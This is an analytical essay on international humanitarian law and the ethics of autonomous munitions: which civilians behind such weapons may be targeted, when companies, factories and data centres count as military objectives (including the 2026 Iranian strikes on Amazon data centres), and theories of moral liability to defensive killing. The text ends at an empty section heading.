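The table shows how the three readings apply to the people behind the munition in a war between states. "Any time" means until the person leaves the forces or is *hors de combat*. "During the act" includes preparation that forms part of the act, and travel to and from it.

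| Person | Melzer | Schmitt | US manual | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving official, serving officer | Any time | Any time | Any time | Settled |
| Approving official, civilian | Protected | Protected | Probably protected | Inference |
| Commander | Any time | Any time | Any time | Settled |
| Officer who loads the target profile | Any time | Any time | Any time | Settled |
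| Civilian who loads it for one mission | During the act | During the act | During the act | Inference from a close example |
| Operator, soldier | Any time | Any time | Any time | Settled |
| Operator, civilian | During the act | During the act | During the act | Settled while controlling an attack |
| Field engineer, preparing a munition for a planned launch | During the act | During the act | During the act | Inference from a close example |
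| Field engineer, patching the whole stock | Probably protected | Probably during the act | Probably during the act | Disputed |
| Developer, general work on the software | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Widely agreed, except on the US test |
| Developer, fixing a fault for one mission | During the act | During the act | During the act | Inference |
| Factory worker | Protected | Protected | Probably protected | Widely agreed |

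"Protected" means that B may not aim at the person, though they may still be killed in an attack on a military objective. Melzer gives the example of a civilian who drives an ammunition truck from a factory to a port. The truck is a military objective but the driver is not, so an attacker must weigh his likely death in the proportionality assessment. If he delivers the ammunition to a firing position at the front, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and his death no longer counts as civilian harm in that assessment. The same goes for a field engineer who happens to be standing next to a launcher when B bombs it. Whether B may bomb a software company's offices depends on the separate rules for attacking objects.

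### A civilian who loads the target profile

Suppose the army is short of trained officers and has a civilian contractor load the profile. At six in the evening she selects the signatures of the radar vehicles that B's forces are using, copies them to a munition and checks that it has accepted them. A soldier will launch the munition the next morning.

According to Melzer, a civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in an area of hostilities takes a direct part in hostilities, even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day, the target is far away and the crew will choose it only during the flight. This nearly decides the contractor's case, because she does much the same thing, except that she loads information and the munition makes the final choice of target. If anything, her act is closer to the attack, because she influences what the munition hits and a bomb-loader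 does not. Schmitt's test gives the same result, since a munition cannot carry out its mission without a target profile.

The answer changes if she installs a standard library of profiles on every munition that arrives at a depot, when no launch is planned. Melzer puts such preparation for unspecified future attacks outside direct participation. She may use the same cable and files for both jobs, so B can tell them apart only if it knows about the planned mission. If it doesn't, the presumption in her favour applies.

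Her ordinary job may matter more than what she does on one evening. If she prepares a munition like this every day under the commander's orders, she arguably has a continuous combat function and is in effect a member of A's armed forces. B could then lawfully attack her at home. Melzer's guidance supports that reasoning but does not discuss people who load software, and how regular the work must be is open to dispute. The army can avoid the uncertainty by giving the job back to an officer, whose military status is obvious.

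### The engineer who patches between sorties

The field engineer is harder to classify because repair work ranges from preparing a particular attack to general upkeep of equipment. Schmitt reports that many participants at the expert meetings were drawn to a distinction between preparing an aircraft for a specific combat mission, which would be direct participation, and scheduled maintenance at a depot, which would not. Not all of them were satisfied with this distinction.

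Suppose B's forces start covering their radar vehicles with netting, and three munitions come back one morning having found nothing. The engineer adjusts the recognition software on a fourth, which the operator will launch that afternoon. She is working on a particular weapon for a particular attack, so all three readings make her a lawful target while she does it. Replacing a faulty connector on that munition would also make her one, although it would not affect what the munition selects.

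Suppose she writes a patch for the netting and installs it on all 200 munitions at the site. The army launches some every day but has not yet assigned any of these 200 to a mission. On Melzer's reading, she has probably only maintained A's general capacity to attack. Schmitt would probably disagree. He counts someone who teaches a bomber to use a suicide vest as taking a direct part even if the instructor doesn't know the target, because an attack is sure to follow soon. A patch for munitions that will fly within days looks similar. The patch also makes an effective and substantial contribution to combat operations, which is enough under the American wording.

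Schmitt has the stronger argument when launches are daily and the patch responds to something the enemy did the day before. It would be strange if patching one munition made her a target but patching 200, including that one, did not. But his test becomes vague as the delay between patch and launch grows. If the munitions will sit in a warehouse for six months, she is doing ordinary maintenance, and nobody has said at what point between two days and six months the work becomes that.

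The content of the patch might matter too. A patch that only stops the munition from mistaking the weather service's trucks for military radars harms nobody by itself, so it may not reach the threshold of harm. But it could also save munitions for use against real targets, and on Schmitt's view strengthening one's own side is enough to meet the threshold. B will rarely know what is in a patch. It would be bad if engineers exposed themselves to attack by making a weapon less dangerous to civilians, which is a reason to read the threshold narrowly here.

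### The developer at home

Melzer lists scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation, so the developer keeps her protection from direct attack under the guidance. A few experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War, whose expertise might have decided the outcome of the war. Those doubts would extend to an ordinary developer only if her software were exceptionally important to the outcome of a war.

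Schmitt's reasons for protecting the factory worker also apply to her, at least while she works on future versions and knows nothing of particular missions. The American test is less clear. Recognition software contributes substantially to combat if the munition cannot attack without it, but so does every other component. If the test made everyone who produces those components a lawful target, little would remain of the distinction between civilians and combatants. There is a good argument for reading the manual more narrowly than its wording suggests.

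Distance alone does not protect her. Melzer treats remotely piloted aircraft and attacks on computer networks as direct causes of harm, wherever the people behind them are. If the operator calls her during a mission because the munition keeps rejecting a vehicle, and she changes a setting over the network so that it will attack, she has taken part in that attack. The same is true if she tailors an update for a launch planned that evening. On Melzer's account, her protection returns when the work is done, so B may not attack her afterwards at the tram stop.

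One practice falls between these cases, and older law did not have to deal with it. A company may collect recordings from the front every night, retrain its software on them and send an update every week. The developer does not know which munition will use the update or where, so under the guidance she is still building general capacity. A supporter of Schmitt's test could reply that the updates, much like the engineer's patch, serve one type of operation in the near future. But the engineer is at the launch site with weapons about to fly, and Schmitt accepts that closeness in time and place helps to show that an act is integral. A weekly update from a team of fifty people is a weak basis for killing any of them. This conclusion is an inference, and a shorter interval between update and launch would weaken it.

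### Where the decision about targets lies

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that no single person or machine decides what an autonomous weapon attacks. In NATO's planned targeting process, political leaders first settle which kinds of target the alliance may consider. Staff then gather information on candidates, check its quality, assess whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, rank the approved ones and pass them to the forces. The forces must still positively identify the target before they attack. Sari describes selection as a gradual narrowing in which an autonomous weapon performs only some of the later steps.

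The argument bears on the duty to verify that a target is military. The ICRC holds that an operator must do this before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the individual target. The law requires people to verify the actual target, but nobody knows which target that is until the munition finds it, so they can do only part of the verification before launch.

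For the invented munition, intelligence staff gather and check reports of radars in the square. Whoever sets the profile decides which signatures count as military. The munition then selects a vehicle, and the operator may have a few seconds to object. Sari is writing about the attacker's duties, so using this account to decide who may be attacked is an inference. But Melzer gives identifying targets as an example of an act integral to an operation. A civilian analyst who decides which signatures tomorrow's munition will accept is therefore in much the same position as one who picks targets for a pilot, even if she never touches the weapon. Similarly, an engineer's patch is more likely to be direct participation if it changes what A will attack, by making the munition accept a new class of vehicle, than if it only stops the software from crashing.

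Influence over which targets a weapon selects cannot be enough by itself to make someone a lawful target, or the developer could be attacked for having written the code that makes the final match. Targeting authority does not settle the matter either, since a lookout has none and still takes a direct part in hostilities. A civilian minister who once approved a whole class of munitions had a great deal of power over what they may attack, but did not take a direct part, because the approval was not for a particular operation. The same minister would take a direct part by ordering a particular launch. Schmitt endorses a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that ordering an act of direct participation is itself direct participation.

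Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes moving the human decision still further from the attack. Under an "advance control directive", accountable people would authorise a weapon's future actions before a mission that will run too fast, or too slowly, for a human to follow. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Those authorising the mission would prepare by watching simulations that slow down a very fast engagement or speed up a months-long patrol enough for people to follow. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers this as a way to keep moral and legal responsibility with humans and leaves the legal details to others.

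Such a directive could name everyone who approved a strike, which would make responsibility much easier to trace, but being named in it would not make someone a lawful target. Melzer stresses that civilians lose protection because of military necessity during the fighting, not as punishment for wrongdoing. A civilian who signs a directive for tomorrow's search of a particular square is helping to prepare a specific attack and takes a direct part in hostilities while doing so. If she signs one that covers all such munitions for the next two years, she is making general policy, and B may not target her for it, even though she might have far more influence over who dies than the operator who presses the launch button. A court may still be able to hold her to account, and whether she is morally liable to harm is a separate question.

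### When participation ends

The time at which the munition stops searching may determine whether an attack on a civilian is lawful, but it doesn't matter for a soldier, who remains a lawful target until leaving the forces or becoming hors de combat. Melzer counts preparation for a specific act, travel to the place and the return as part of a civilian's participation. The return ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for instance by storing the equipment and doing something else. Where no travel is necessary, as with remote-controlled weapons, participation covers only the act and the preparation that forms part of it.

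Suppose a civilian launches the munition from a van, switches off the radio link and drives home while the munition can still search for another 40 minutes. The nearest comparison is a mine. The person who lays it directly causes the explosion, however long it takes, and Schmitt makes the same point about a pressure-activated bomb that lies in a road for days. But the delay does not prolong that person's participation. Under Melzer's rule, the mine-layer regains protection after returning home, even while the mine is still live. By analogy, so does the civilian with the van, though this is an inference because neither Melzer nor Schmitt discusses a munition that is still searching.

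A munition in flight is more like a mine than a very slow shell, because whoever launched it, like whoever laid a mine, has given up control and can do no more harm with that weapon. One could argue that it is like the shell, so the attack is still going on and the person who launched it is still participating. But a civilian's protection is suspended because the civilian poses a military threat at the time, and killing the van driver would not bring the munition down or change its course.

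A civilian operator who stays at the console, by contrast, is still taking part in the operation, because he watches the link, reports what the munition has found and decides whether to let an attack go ahead. Sari's account strengthens this conclusion, because part of the verification remains to be done after launch. The operator's participation lasts until the munition strikes, someone deactivates it, or he hands over his shift and leaves. Aborting one dive does not end his participation if the munition goes on searching. Losing the link probably doesn't end it at once either, if he is still trying to restore contact.

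The uncomfortable result is that a civilian who stays to prevent a mistake remains a lawful target, while one who walks away does not. An army should not respond by leaving weapons unsupervised, since it can put a soldier at the console, who was a lawful target anyway. B has a reason to hesitate before attacking the console, because the operator may be the only person able to stop the munition. If his equipment only lets him abort, killing him removes no threat to B, and the case for calling him a direct participant is much weaker, though B would need unusually good intelligence to know that his control was so limited.

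Some autonomous weapons could stand guard for months. A civilian who switches one on and leaves is like one who lays a mine. If she returns every week to update the weapon's profile and renew its permission to fire, each visit is a new act of participation, and she regains protection from attack between visits. Melzer calls this the "revolving door" and defends it as a deliberate part of the law, because a civilian's past conduct does not reliably predict what she will do next.

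Not everyone accepts the revolving door. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), a summary of the American manual, emphasises that civilians lose protection only while they participate directly, and that governments cannot create new lawful targets simply by designating them. That position applies to someone who takes part once, but the manual's 2016 edition denied revolving-door protection to civilians who take part repeatedly. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2006 for members of armed organisations who commit a chain of attacks, reasoning that their rest between attacks is only preparation for the next one. The woman with the Monday visits would therefore be much less safe on a Wednesday under the American and Israeli approaches than under the ICRC's.

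### If the operator surrenders while the munition is still searching

Now suppose B's soldiers reach the launch site 20 minutes into the search. The operator, a soldier, puts down the controller and raises his hands. The weapon has 40 minutes of flight left, and B has a radar vehicle in the square.

Additional Protocol I protects a person who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, provided that he abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. A weapon he launched earlier probably doesn't count as a hostile act that he is still committing, although no source decides this exact case. Schmitt cites a respected commentary under which a hostile act implies that the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. An operator who no longer controls the weapon is doing neither, and the launch was over before he surrendered. The rule would also protect very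 few people if soldiers lost its protection because of the continuing effects of what they had done before. For example, a gunner who surrenders while his last shell is in the air is still protected when it lands.

An operator who raises a hand in surrender but keeps steering the munition, or secretly sends it new instructions, has not surrendered. Faking surrender to draw enemy soldiers under the munition and kill them would be perfidy, a serious violation of the law of war.

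A harder case is an operator who surrenders honestly but refuses to send the abort command. Melzer holds that a civilian who refuses to help one side, for instance by acting as a lookout, has not caused it the kind of harm that direct participation in hostilities requires. By analogy, the operator's refusal is not a hostile act. The analogy is imperfect because the operator created the danger and the civilian did not, but B still may not shoot the operator for refusing. The Third Geneva Convention also forbids B to torture or coerce prisoners of war for information, which would include the code for the abort command. B may ask him, use the captured console itself, move its radar vehicle or shoot the munition down. A's commander, who has not been captured, must still cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

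Surrender protects a civilian operator's life in the same way, but he is more exposed to prosecution afterwards. A soldier has combatant immunity, so B cannot prosecute him for destroying a radar vehicle in a lawful attack. A civilian contractor whom A formally authorised to accompany its forces is entitled to prisoner-of-war status, but he lacks this immunity unless A has in effect made him part of those forces. If he lacks it, B may try him under its own law for the deaths of the vehicle's crew.

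## May the companies, factories and data centres behind the weapon be struck?

State B may not target the worker who assembled the munition, or the developer who wrote its recognition software, unless they take a direct part in the hostilities. But B can sometimes lawfully bomb the buildings these people work in, even if everyone inside is a civilian, because whether a building may be attacked depends on what it does for the enemy's forces.

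### The test in Article 52

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

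Schmitt explains the four routes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. Nature covers inherently military things, such as warplanes. Location covers places of military importance, such as a bridge the enemy needs for resupply. When civilian buildings become targets, it is usually through their use, meaning what they do for the enemy's forces now, or their purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with them. Purpose requires enough evidence for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen. A mere possibility isn't enough, since almost any building could serve an army one day.

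B has to apply the test to each building separately. It cannot decide that A's drone industry is a military objective and then bomb whatever belongs to it. The prevailing view, also found in the American manual, is that B must presume a building is civilian when in doubt.

The test for a lawful target concerns present circumstances, so past military use alone does not meet it. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* reports that Waltz, an American ambassador, defended attacks on infrastructure that has "clearly and historically been used for dual military purposes", but the historical use he cites is not enough by itself. The tanker *Stena Imperative* had once carried fuel for the US military, but it was in a civilian repair yard when an Iranian strike hit it on 2 March 2026. Amnesty International's *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia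 may constitute war crimes* (2026) classes it as a civilian object at that time.

### A drone factory and a software office

The factory that assembles the invented munition easily meets both parts of the test, because it supplies the weapons and destroying it would leave A with fewer to launch. According to Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics*, the advantage does not have to be immediate or close to the front, as long as the attacker's expectation of it is reasonable rather than speculative.

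Suppliers are harder to classify. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for making drones. In Schmitt's analysis, a warehouse that regularly passes components to military users is a military objective, but one that only stocks parts an army might buy is not. By the same reasoning, if a firm's small electric motors go into both toys and munitions, B would need evidence that motors from its plant reach the munition factory.

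A defence contract does not by itself make a developer's office a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, argues in Amazon's case that the object struck must itself serve the military. An office that sends the army new recognition software every week probably makes an effective contribution to military action, but one that only handles the company's payroll does not.

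It is less clear that the office meets the second part of the test. If the code is also stored elsewhere and the team can work from home the next morning, bombing the building achieves very little. A software office's value is mostly its staff, and B may not target them. An attack whose only real benefit is the programmers' deaths would be an attack on civilians, even if B called the building the target. Klonowska and Schmitt do not discuss such an office, so this is an inference from the general rules.

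### A training cluster and a shared cloud

Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data centre can be a target only if it is in military use now or its operators plan such use. Having trained a military model in the past is not enough. The Intercept (2026) raised the question about an Amazon data centre in Indiana that helped to build Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, answered that the site could be targetable if it is currently training the model for military operations, for example to classify objects better.

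If a cluster trained the munition's software last year and is now used for a translation app, it is a civilian object. If it retrains the software every week on recordings from the front, it is probably a military objective, even between training runs, because the next run is part of its intended use.

The cloud data centre rents computing power to thousands of customers, mostly banks, shops and hospitals. People call such places "dual-use", but that is not a separate legal category, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* points out. If A's army processes intelligence on some of the servers, the majority view is that the whole building becomes a military objective, however small the army's share. Schmitt prefers a minority view, under which the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. On a site with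 several separate buildings, both views limit the target to those the army uses.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are stricter. They argue that an attack on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army uses the centre, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This argument is hard to reconcile with the majority view, since a bomb aimed at a building that counts as one military objective has a specific target. Their concern about civilian customers seems better suited to the proportionality judgement.

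B may not know whether the army uses the data centre. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that cloud systems are often opaque even to the companies that run them. B has to find out before it attacks, and if it cannot, the presumption of civilian status protects the data centre.

### Objects that only pay for the war

The US Department of Defense reads "military action" more broadly than most governments do. Its manual includes objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". On a common reading, this allows attacks on oil for export because the revenue pays for the war, even if the enemy's forces use none of the oil.

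Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject this argument. Nearly all productive work in a country at war helps to finance the war, so the argument has no obvious limit. Lost revenue also may never weaken the forces, since its effect depends on markets, budgets and purchasing decisions. A refinery that supplies the army is still a target because the army uses its fuel.

*Targeting Enemy Logistics* reads the American position more narrowly, so that an object still needs a discernible causal link to military action. When American forces bombed Kharg Island in 2026, they hit stores of mines and missiles but spared Iran's main oil export facilities. Sparing them is modest evidence of a legal view, since, as the essay acknowledges, Washington may only have wanted to avoid a jump in oil prices.

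On the broad reading, a data centre with no military customers could become a target because its profits and taxes support the state. The United States would have a lot to lose from that rule, since it has 45 per cent of the world's more than 12,000 data centres, according to Moffet and Travers.

According to Schmitt, pressure on an enemy to stop fighting is not a military advantage either. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred the distinction between the two when it wrote that few military advantages are "more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Taken literally, that would justify bombing anything whose loss would push a government to make peace.

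### The workers inside

Assembly workers do not become targets when their factory does, because people lose civilian protection through their own conduct, not through the status of the building they are in. B may not time the attack to kill as many of them as possible. If it can destroy the machines as effectively at night, with 20 people in the factory instead of 400, the duty of precaution requires it to attack then where feasible.

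B must also ask whether the expected deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. How much the workers count in that judgement has been disputed. The first edition of the American manual, in 2015, let attackers disregard harm to people who knowingly work in places such as munitions factories, on the theory that these workers had accepted the risk. The 2016 revision requires commanders to take them into account, unless they are directly participating in hostilities. Some lawyers think such workers count, but less than a passer-by would.

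The case for counting these workers fully is stronger. The proportionality rule refers to civilian life and does not rank civilians by employer. A discount would create a class of civilians who are only partly protected, although under the law civilians otherwise lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The theory of accepted risk also assumes that workers know what they are working on and could refuse. A technician who replaces disks in a shared data centre may not know that an army is one of its customers. Attacking a munitions factory can still be lawful if its workers are counted fully, because destroying it may bring a military advantage large enough to outweigh many deaths.

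In the Wildberries case, Schmitt treats civilians inside a warehouse as protected whichever view one takes of the building, so the eight employees would count in the judgement even if Zelensky was right about the components. In *Clouds of war* (2026), UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, asks whether staff who keep a dual-use data centre running could be taking a direct part in hostilities, but leaves the question open.

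### When the servers stop

Bombing a data centre can harm people who live nowhere near it. Klonowska and Schmitt describe two views of the civilian servers inside a building that has become a military objective. The United States and Israel treat these servers as part of the target, at least if the attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest, so their loss does not count as civilian harm. The ICRC and others would count it as civilian harm. Another dispute is whether data is an "object" in law, which affects whether the loss of a bank's records counts as damage.

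On either view, B must consider foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage outside the building. These include the deaths of patients if a hospital loses the systems it needs to treat them. Inconvenience alone does not count. In Klonowska and Schmitt's example, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would count only if it led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. It remains unsettled whether a system's loss of function can count by itself.

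This leaves a gap because, on the narrowest view, a strike could stop payments across a country for a week without that disruption counting in the judgement, unless someone foreseeably went hungry or died. Attackers will also seldom know which services run in a particular building. Moffet and Travers say they should consider water, electricity, transport and hospitals, which is reasonable when the target is a big cloud provider, even if the attackers have no list of its customers.

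If A's army keeps copies of its data in three places, destroying one copy still brings some military advantage, according to Klonowska and Schmitt, but a small one. A small advantage can justify less civilian harm.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against several neighbouring states. On 1 March its Shahed 136 drones struck two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a drone that hit nearby. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can keep running. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain.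 Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Fortune (2026).

In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was still offline. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

Iranian state television linked the attack to the centres' role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". In one translation, the aim was to "identify" that role. Klonowska and Schmitt object that an attacker must establish what a building does before striking it.

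Lawyers disagreed about how firmly to condemn the strikes. Moffet and Travers called them likely war crimes because there was no public sign that either country's centres served military AI. Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt thought the public facts did not allow a definitive judgement, but said the strikes broke the law unless the centres were in military use or almost certain to be in future. They add that American military use is doubtful because the United States requires contractors to keep its military data on American soil or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception. Other forces could still have used the centres. In late April, UNIDIR also knew of no public information that would settle the question.

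On the evidence, the strikes were probably unlawful, mainly because of the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Iran might have had secret intelligence about the servers, but it never published any.

Like Iran, American and Israeli forces attacked data centres. They bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers, who had too little information to judge those attacks.

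### Companies on a list

On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, among them Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Intel. Their stated reason was that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Business Recorder's *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026) reports that the Guards promised to destroy company units "in exchange for every assassination" from the evening of 1 April and advised employees to leave their workplaces.

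Article 52 applies to particular objects, so naming a company does not meet its test. If certain servers were helping to track people for air strikes, those servers could be a military objective, but the company's sales office in another city would not be. The warning to employees might save lives, but it does not reduce the protection of those who stay. If Iran meant its "exchange" as a reprisal, it would also have to meet the strict conditions for reprisals.

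A strike on an Amazon facility in Bahrain followed within about a day. The Guards said it was retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. On 21 July, after fighting had resumed, the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure there. They said they were responding to an American attack the day before on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Kamiar (2026) in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Neither Amazon nor the two governments confirmed the July strike. According to BTW Media, the AWS region was already down, and AWS's status page showed no new damage.

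The legal analyses of the March strikes do not cover these later ones, but the same reasoning applies. Neither the assassinations nor the attack on Darkhovin could make an Amazon building a military objective. Iran would have had to show how the building was serving enemy forces at the time.

### Rezaei's threat

In an interview CNN broadcast on 30 November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that if the United States attacked again, "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). He meant American-owned sites in the Middle East, including some still under construction. He predicted that this would set off "the greatest economic crisis of the century" in the United States, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in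 Middle East*.

The prediction is doubtful. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) counts about 115 data centres in the six Gulf states and says that a widespread, sustained attack on them would probably affect the region's economies but would not make the American one collapse. The stated aim is the bigger legal problem, because Rezaei spoke of American families' investments, and an economic loss of that kind is not a military advantage. Even the American war-sustaining position would be a poor defence if, as *Targeting Enemy Logistics* argues, it requires a causal link to military action. An unfinished data centre contributes nothing yet, so Iran would also need reliable evidence that an enemy's forces were going to use it. A specific site with such a military role could still be a lawful target, whatever Rezaei said about the economy.

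### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The military AI in that war included decision-support systems such as the American Maven, which helps people choose targets and is not an autonomous weapon. Nobody has produced public evidence that the Amazon centres trained or ran an autonomous weapon. The strikes show that a state at war will treat commercial computing as part of the enemy's military effort, and that a few drones can put a cloud region out of action for months. The strikes are only indirect evidence of what a state would do about the companies behind an autonomous weapon.

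The military advantage of destroying a data centre also depends on which of the two kinds of system it supports. Decision-support software may need a distant data centre all day, so destroying the centre can slow the next round of strikes. Klonowska and Schmitt note that militaries often put the computing for very fast tasks on the weapon itself, because sending data back and forth takes too long. If the invented munition recognises radar vehicles with its own processor, bombing the data centre will not stop one that is already searching, though it could stop next week's update. Suppose B has just covered its vehicles with netting that confuses the software. Destroying the cluster that would retrain the software might keep the netting effective for weeks, which is a definite advantage if no other cluster can take over.

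### Keeping military and civilian computing apart

States must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers think states must therefore physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. UNIDIR treats the extent of the duty as unresolved. Klonowska and Schmitt describe several options, from a purely military data centre, such as South Korea's, to a rule that military systems may share buildings only with less critical civilian services.

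Separating military from civilian computing has drawbacks. Israel argues that the big cloud companies offer computing power that a state could not otherwise obtain. But some separation already exists. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, according to The Intercept.

Separating military from civilian data centres would protect civilians well against an enemy that tries to follow the law. A data centre without military customers is not a military objective, and an attack on the military one would not cut off hospitals that use a different building. The military centre's staff and anyone living next to it would be in more danger, so its location matters too.

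The enemy also must be able to tell military data centres from civilian ones, and secrecy makes this difficult. Amazon does not publish the locations of the data centres it runs for the Pentagon. A state could instead identify the civilian centres and promise that its forces will not use them, but an enemy would have little reason to believe the promise without inspections, and a single breach would discredit it.

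Separation would do much less against an attacker who wants to cause economic damage. In March, Iran hit data centres that, as far as anyone has shown, had no military customers. Rezaei's threat is aimed at the civilian value of the buildings. Backups in another region would protect customers in the Gulf more reliably, since they work whether or not the attacker cares about the law.

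## Who is morally liable when no soldier is within reach?

Suppose A's munitions have killed several of B's radar crews. B cannot find A's launch teams, which move every night, but its agents know where the developer of the munitions' recognition software lives. The law protects her at home unless she is taking a direct part in the hostilities there. B's commanders may still doubt that she is morally protected as well, since she has arguably done more to kill those crews than the soldier who launched the munitions.

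Philosophers treat this as a question of liability to defensive harm. A person is liable to attack if, because of what they have done or threaten to do, attacking them would not wrong them. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason, because it concerns who should be harmed when somebody must be. If A has given up its attacks for good, nobody on A's side is liable to defensive killing for the earlier strikes, however guilty they are, though whether to punish them is a separate question.

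### Soldiers, arms workers and farmers

Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked, and that soldiers lose it as a class because they train to fight, carry weapons and must fight on command. Even a conscript with few options has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". This applies to soldiers on both sides, whichever side started the war, and to soldiers at rest. When soldiers came upon an unsuspecting enemy and chose not to shoot, Walzer considers their restraint kind but not morally required.

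Walzer argues that arms workers lose only part of their protection, while people who make army rations keep all of theirs, because soldiers would need food in peacetime too. In his view, an enemy may attack workers in a tank factory, but only at the factory and only if it cannot stop their work another way without significant risk. But the law protects them from direct attack even there.

On Walzer's view, B may kill the operator wherever it finds him if he is a soldier. The developer is like the tank worker, because soldiers need her software to fight. B may attack her at the office if it has no safer way to stop the work, but not at home. The distinction is less clear if she writes the software at home, because Walzer spares arms workers there on the grounds that they aren't doing anything threatening, and she would be during working hours. A civilian official who approved the munition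 years ago fits neither category, because he doesn't fight or make weapons.

In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, the philosopher Fabre (2009) questions the contrast between supplying soldiers with arms and supplying them with food, because a starving soldier cannot fight any more than an unarmed one can. But like McMahan, she thinks most civilians contribute too little to a war to be liable to attack, including most of those who supply food or weapons. A few developers might be exceptions, though, because one team's code could make the final match in every munition A launches.

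It is also unclear what counts as a "small" contribution. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman complain that philosophers who rely on this idea have said little about what it means. In *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, Sartorio challenges the assumption that one person can be more of a cause than another. If Sartorio is right, the defence of civilians must rest on something other than the size of their contribution.

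### Responsibility instead of uniforms

McMahan holds that people are liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through action that lacks an objective justification. A soldier who fights for a just cause by permissible means is not liable. If B started the war and A is justifiably defending itself, B cannot claim that any of the seven people behind the munition are liable. The rest of this discussion assumes that A is the aggressor.

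Responsibility in this sense does not require blame. McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The pedestrian may kill him to save herself, because he chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk to others. If she could escape with only a minor injury, she might have to accept that and spare him.

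The operator is more clearly liable than the driver, because the munition is meant to kill. He may sincerely believe that A's war is just, but that belief reduces his responsibility without removing it.

Whether the developer is liable depends on what she could foresee. In another of McMahan's examples, a villain secretly rigs a stranger's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb. The stranger is not responsible for the threat, because he has no reason to expect that a phone call will hurt anyone. If A's army copied a developer's fruit-sorting software without telling her, she would be in the same position, unlike a developer who knowingly writes target-recognition software for a munition.

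McMahan also describes an official whose dishonest arguments made torture legally permissible. A prisoner may harm this official if that is the only way to prevent the torture, even though the official will not carry it out himself. An official who approved the munition using test results he knew were false would be in a similar position. An official who reviewed it honestly, years before A's government planned to attack anyone, would bear much less responsibility.

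### Would killing them stop anything?

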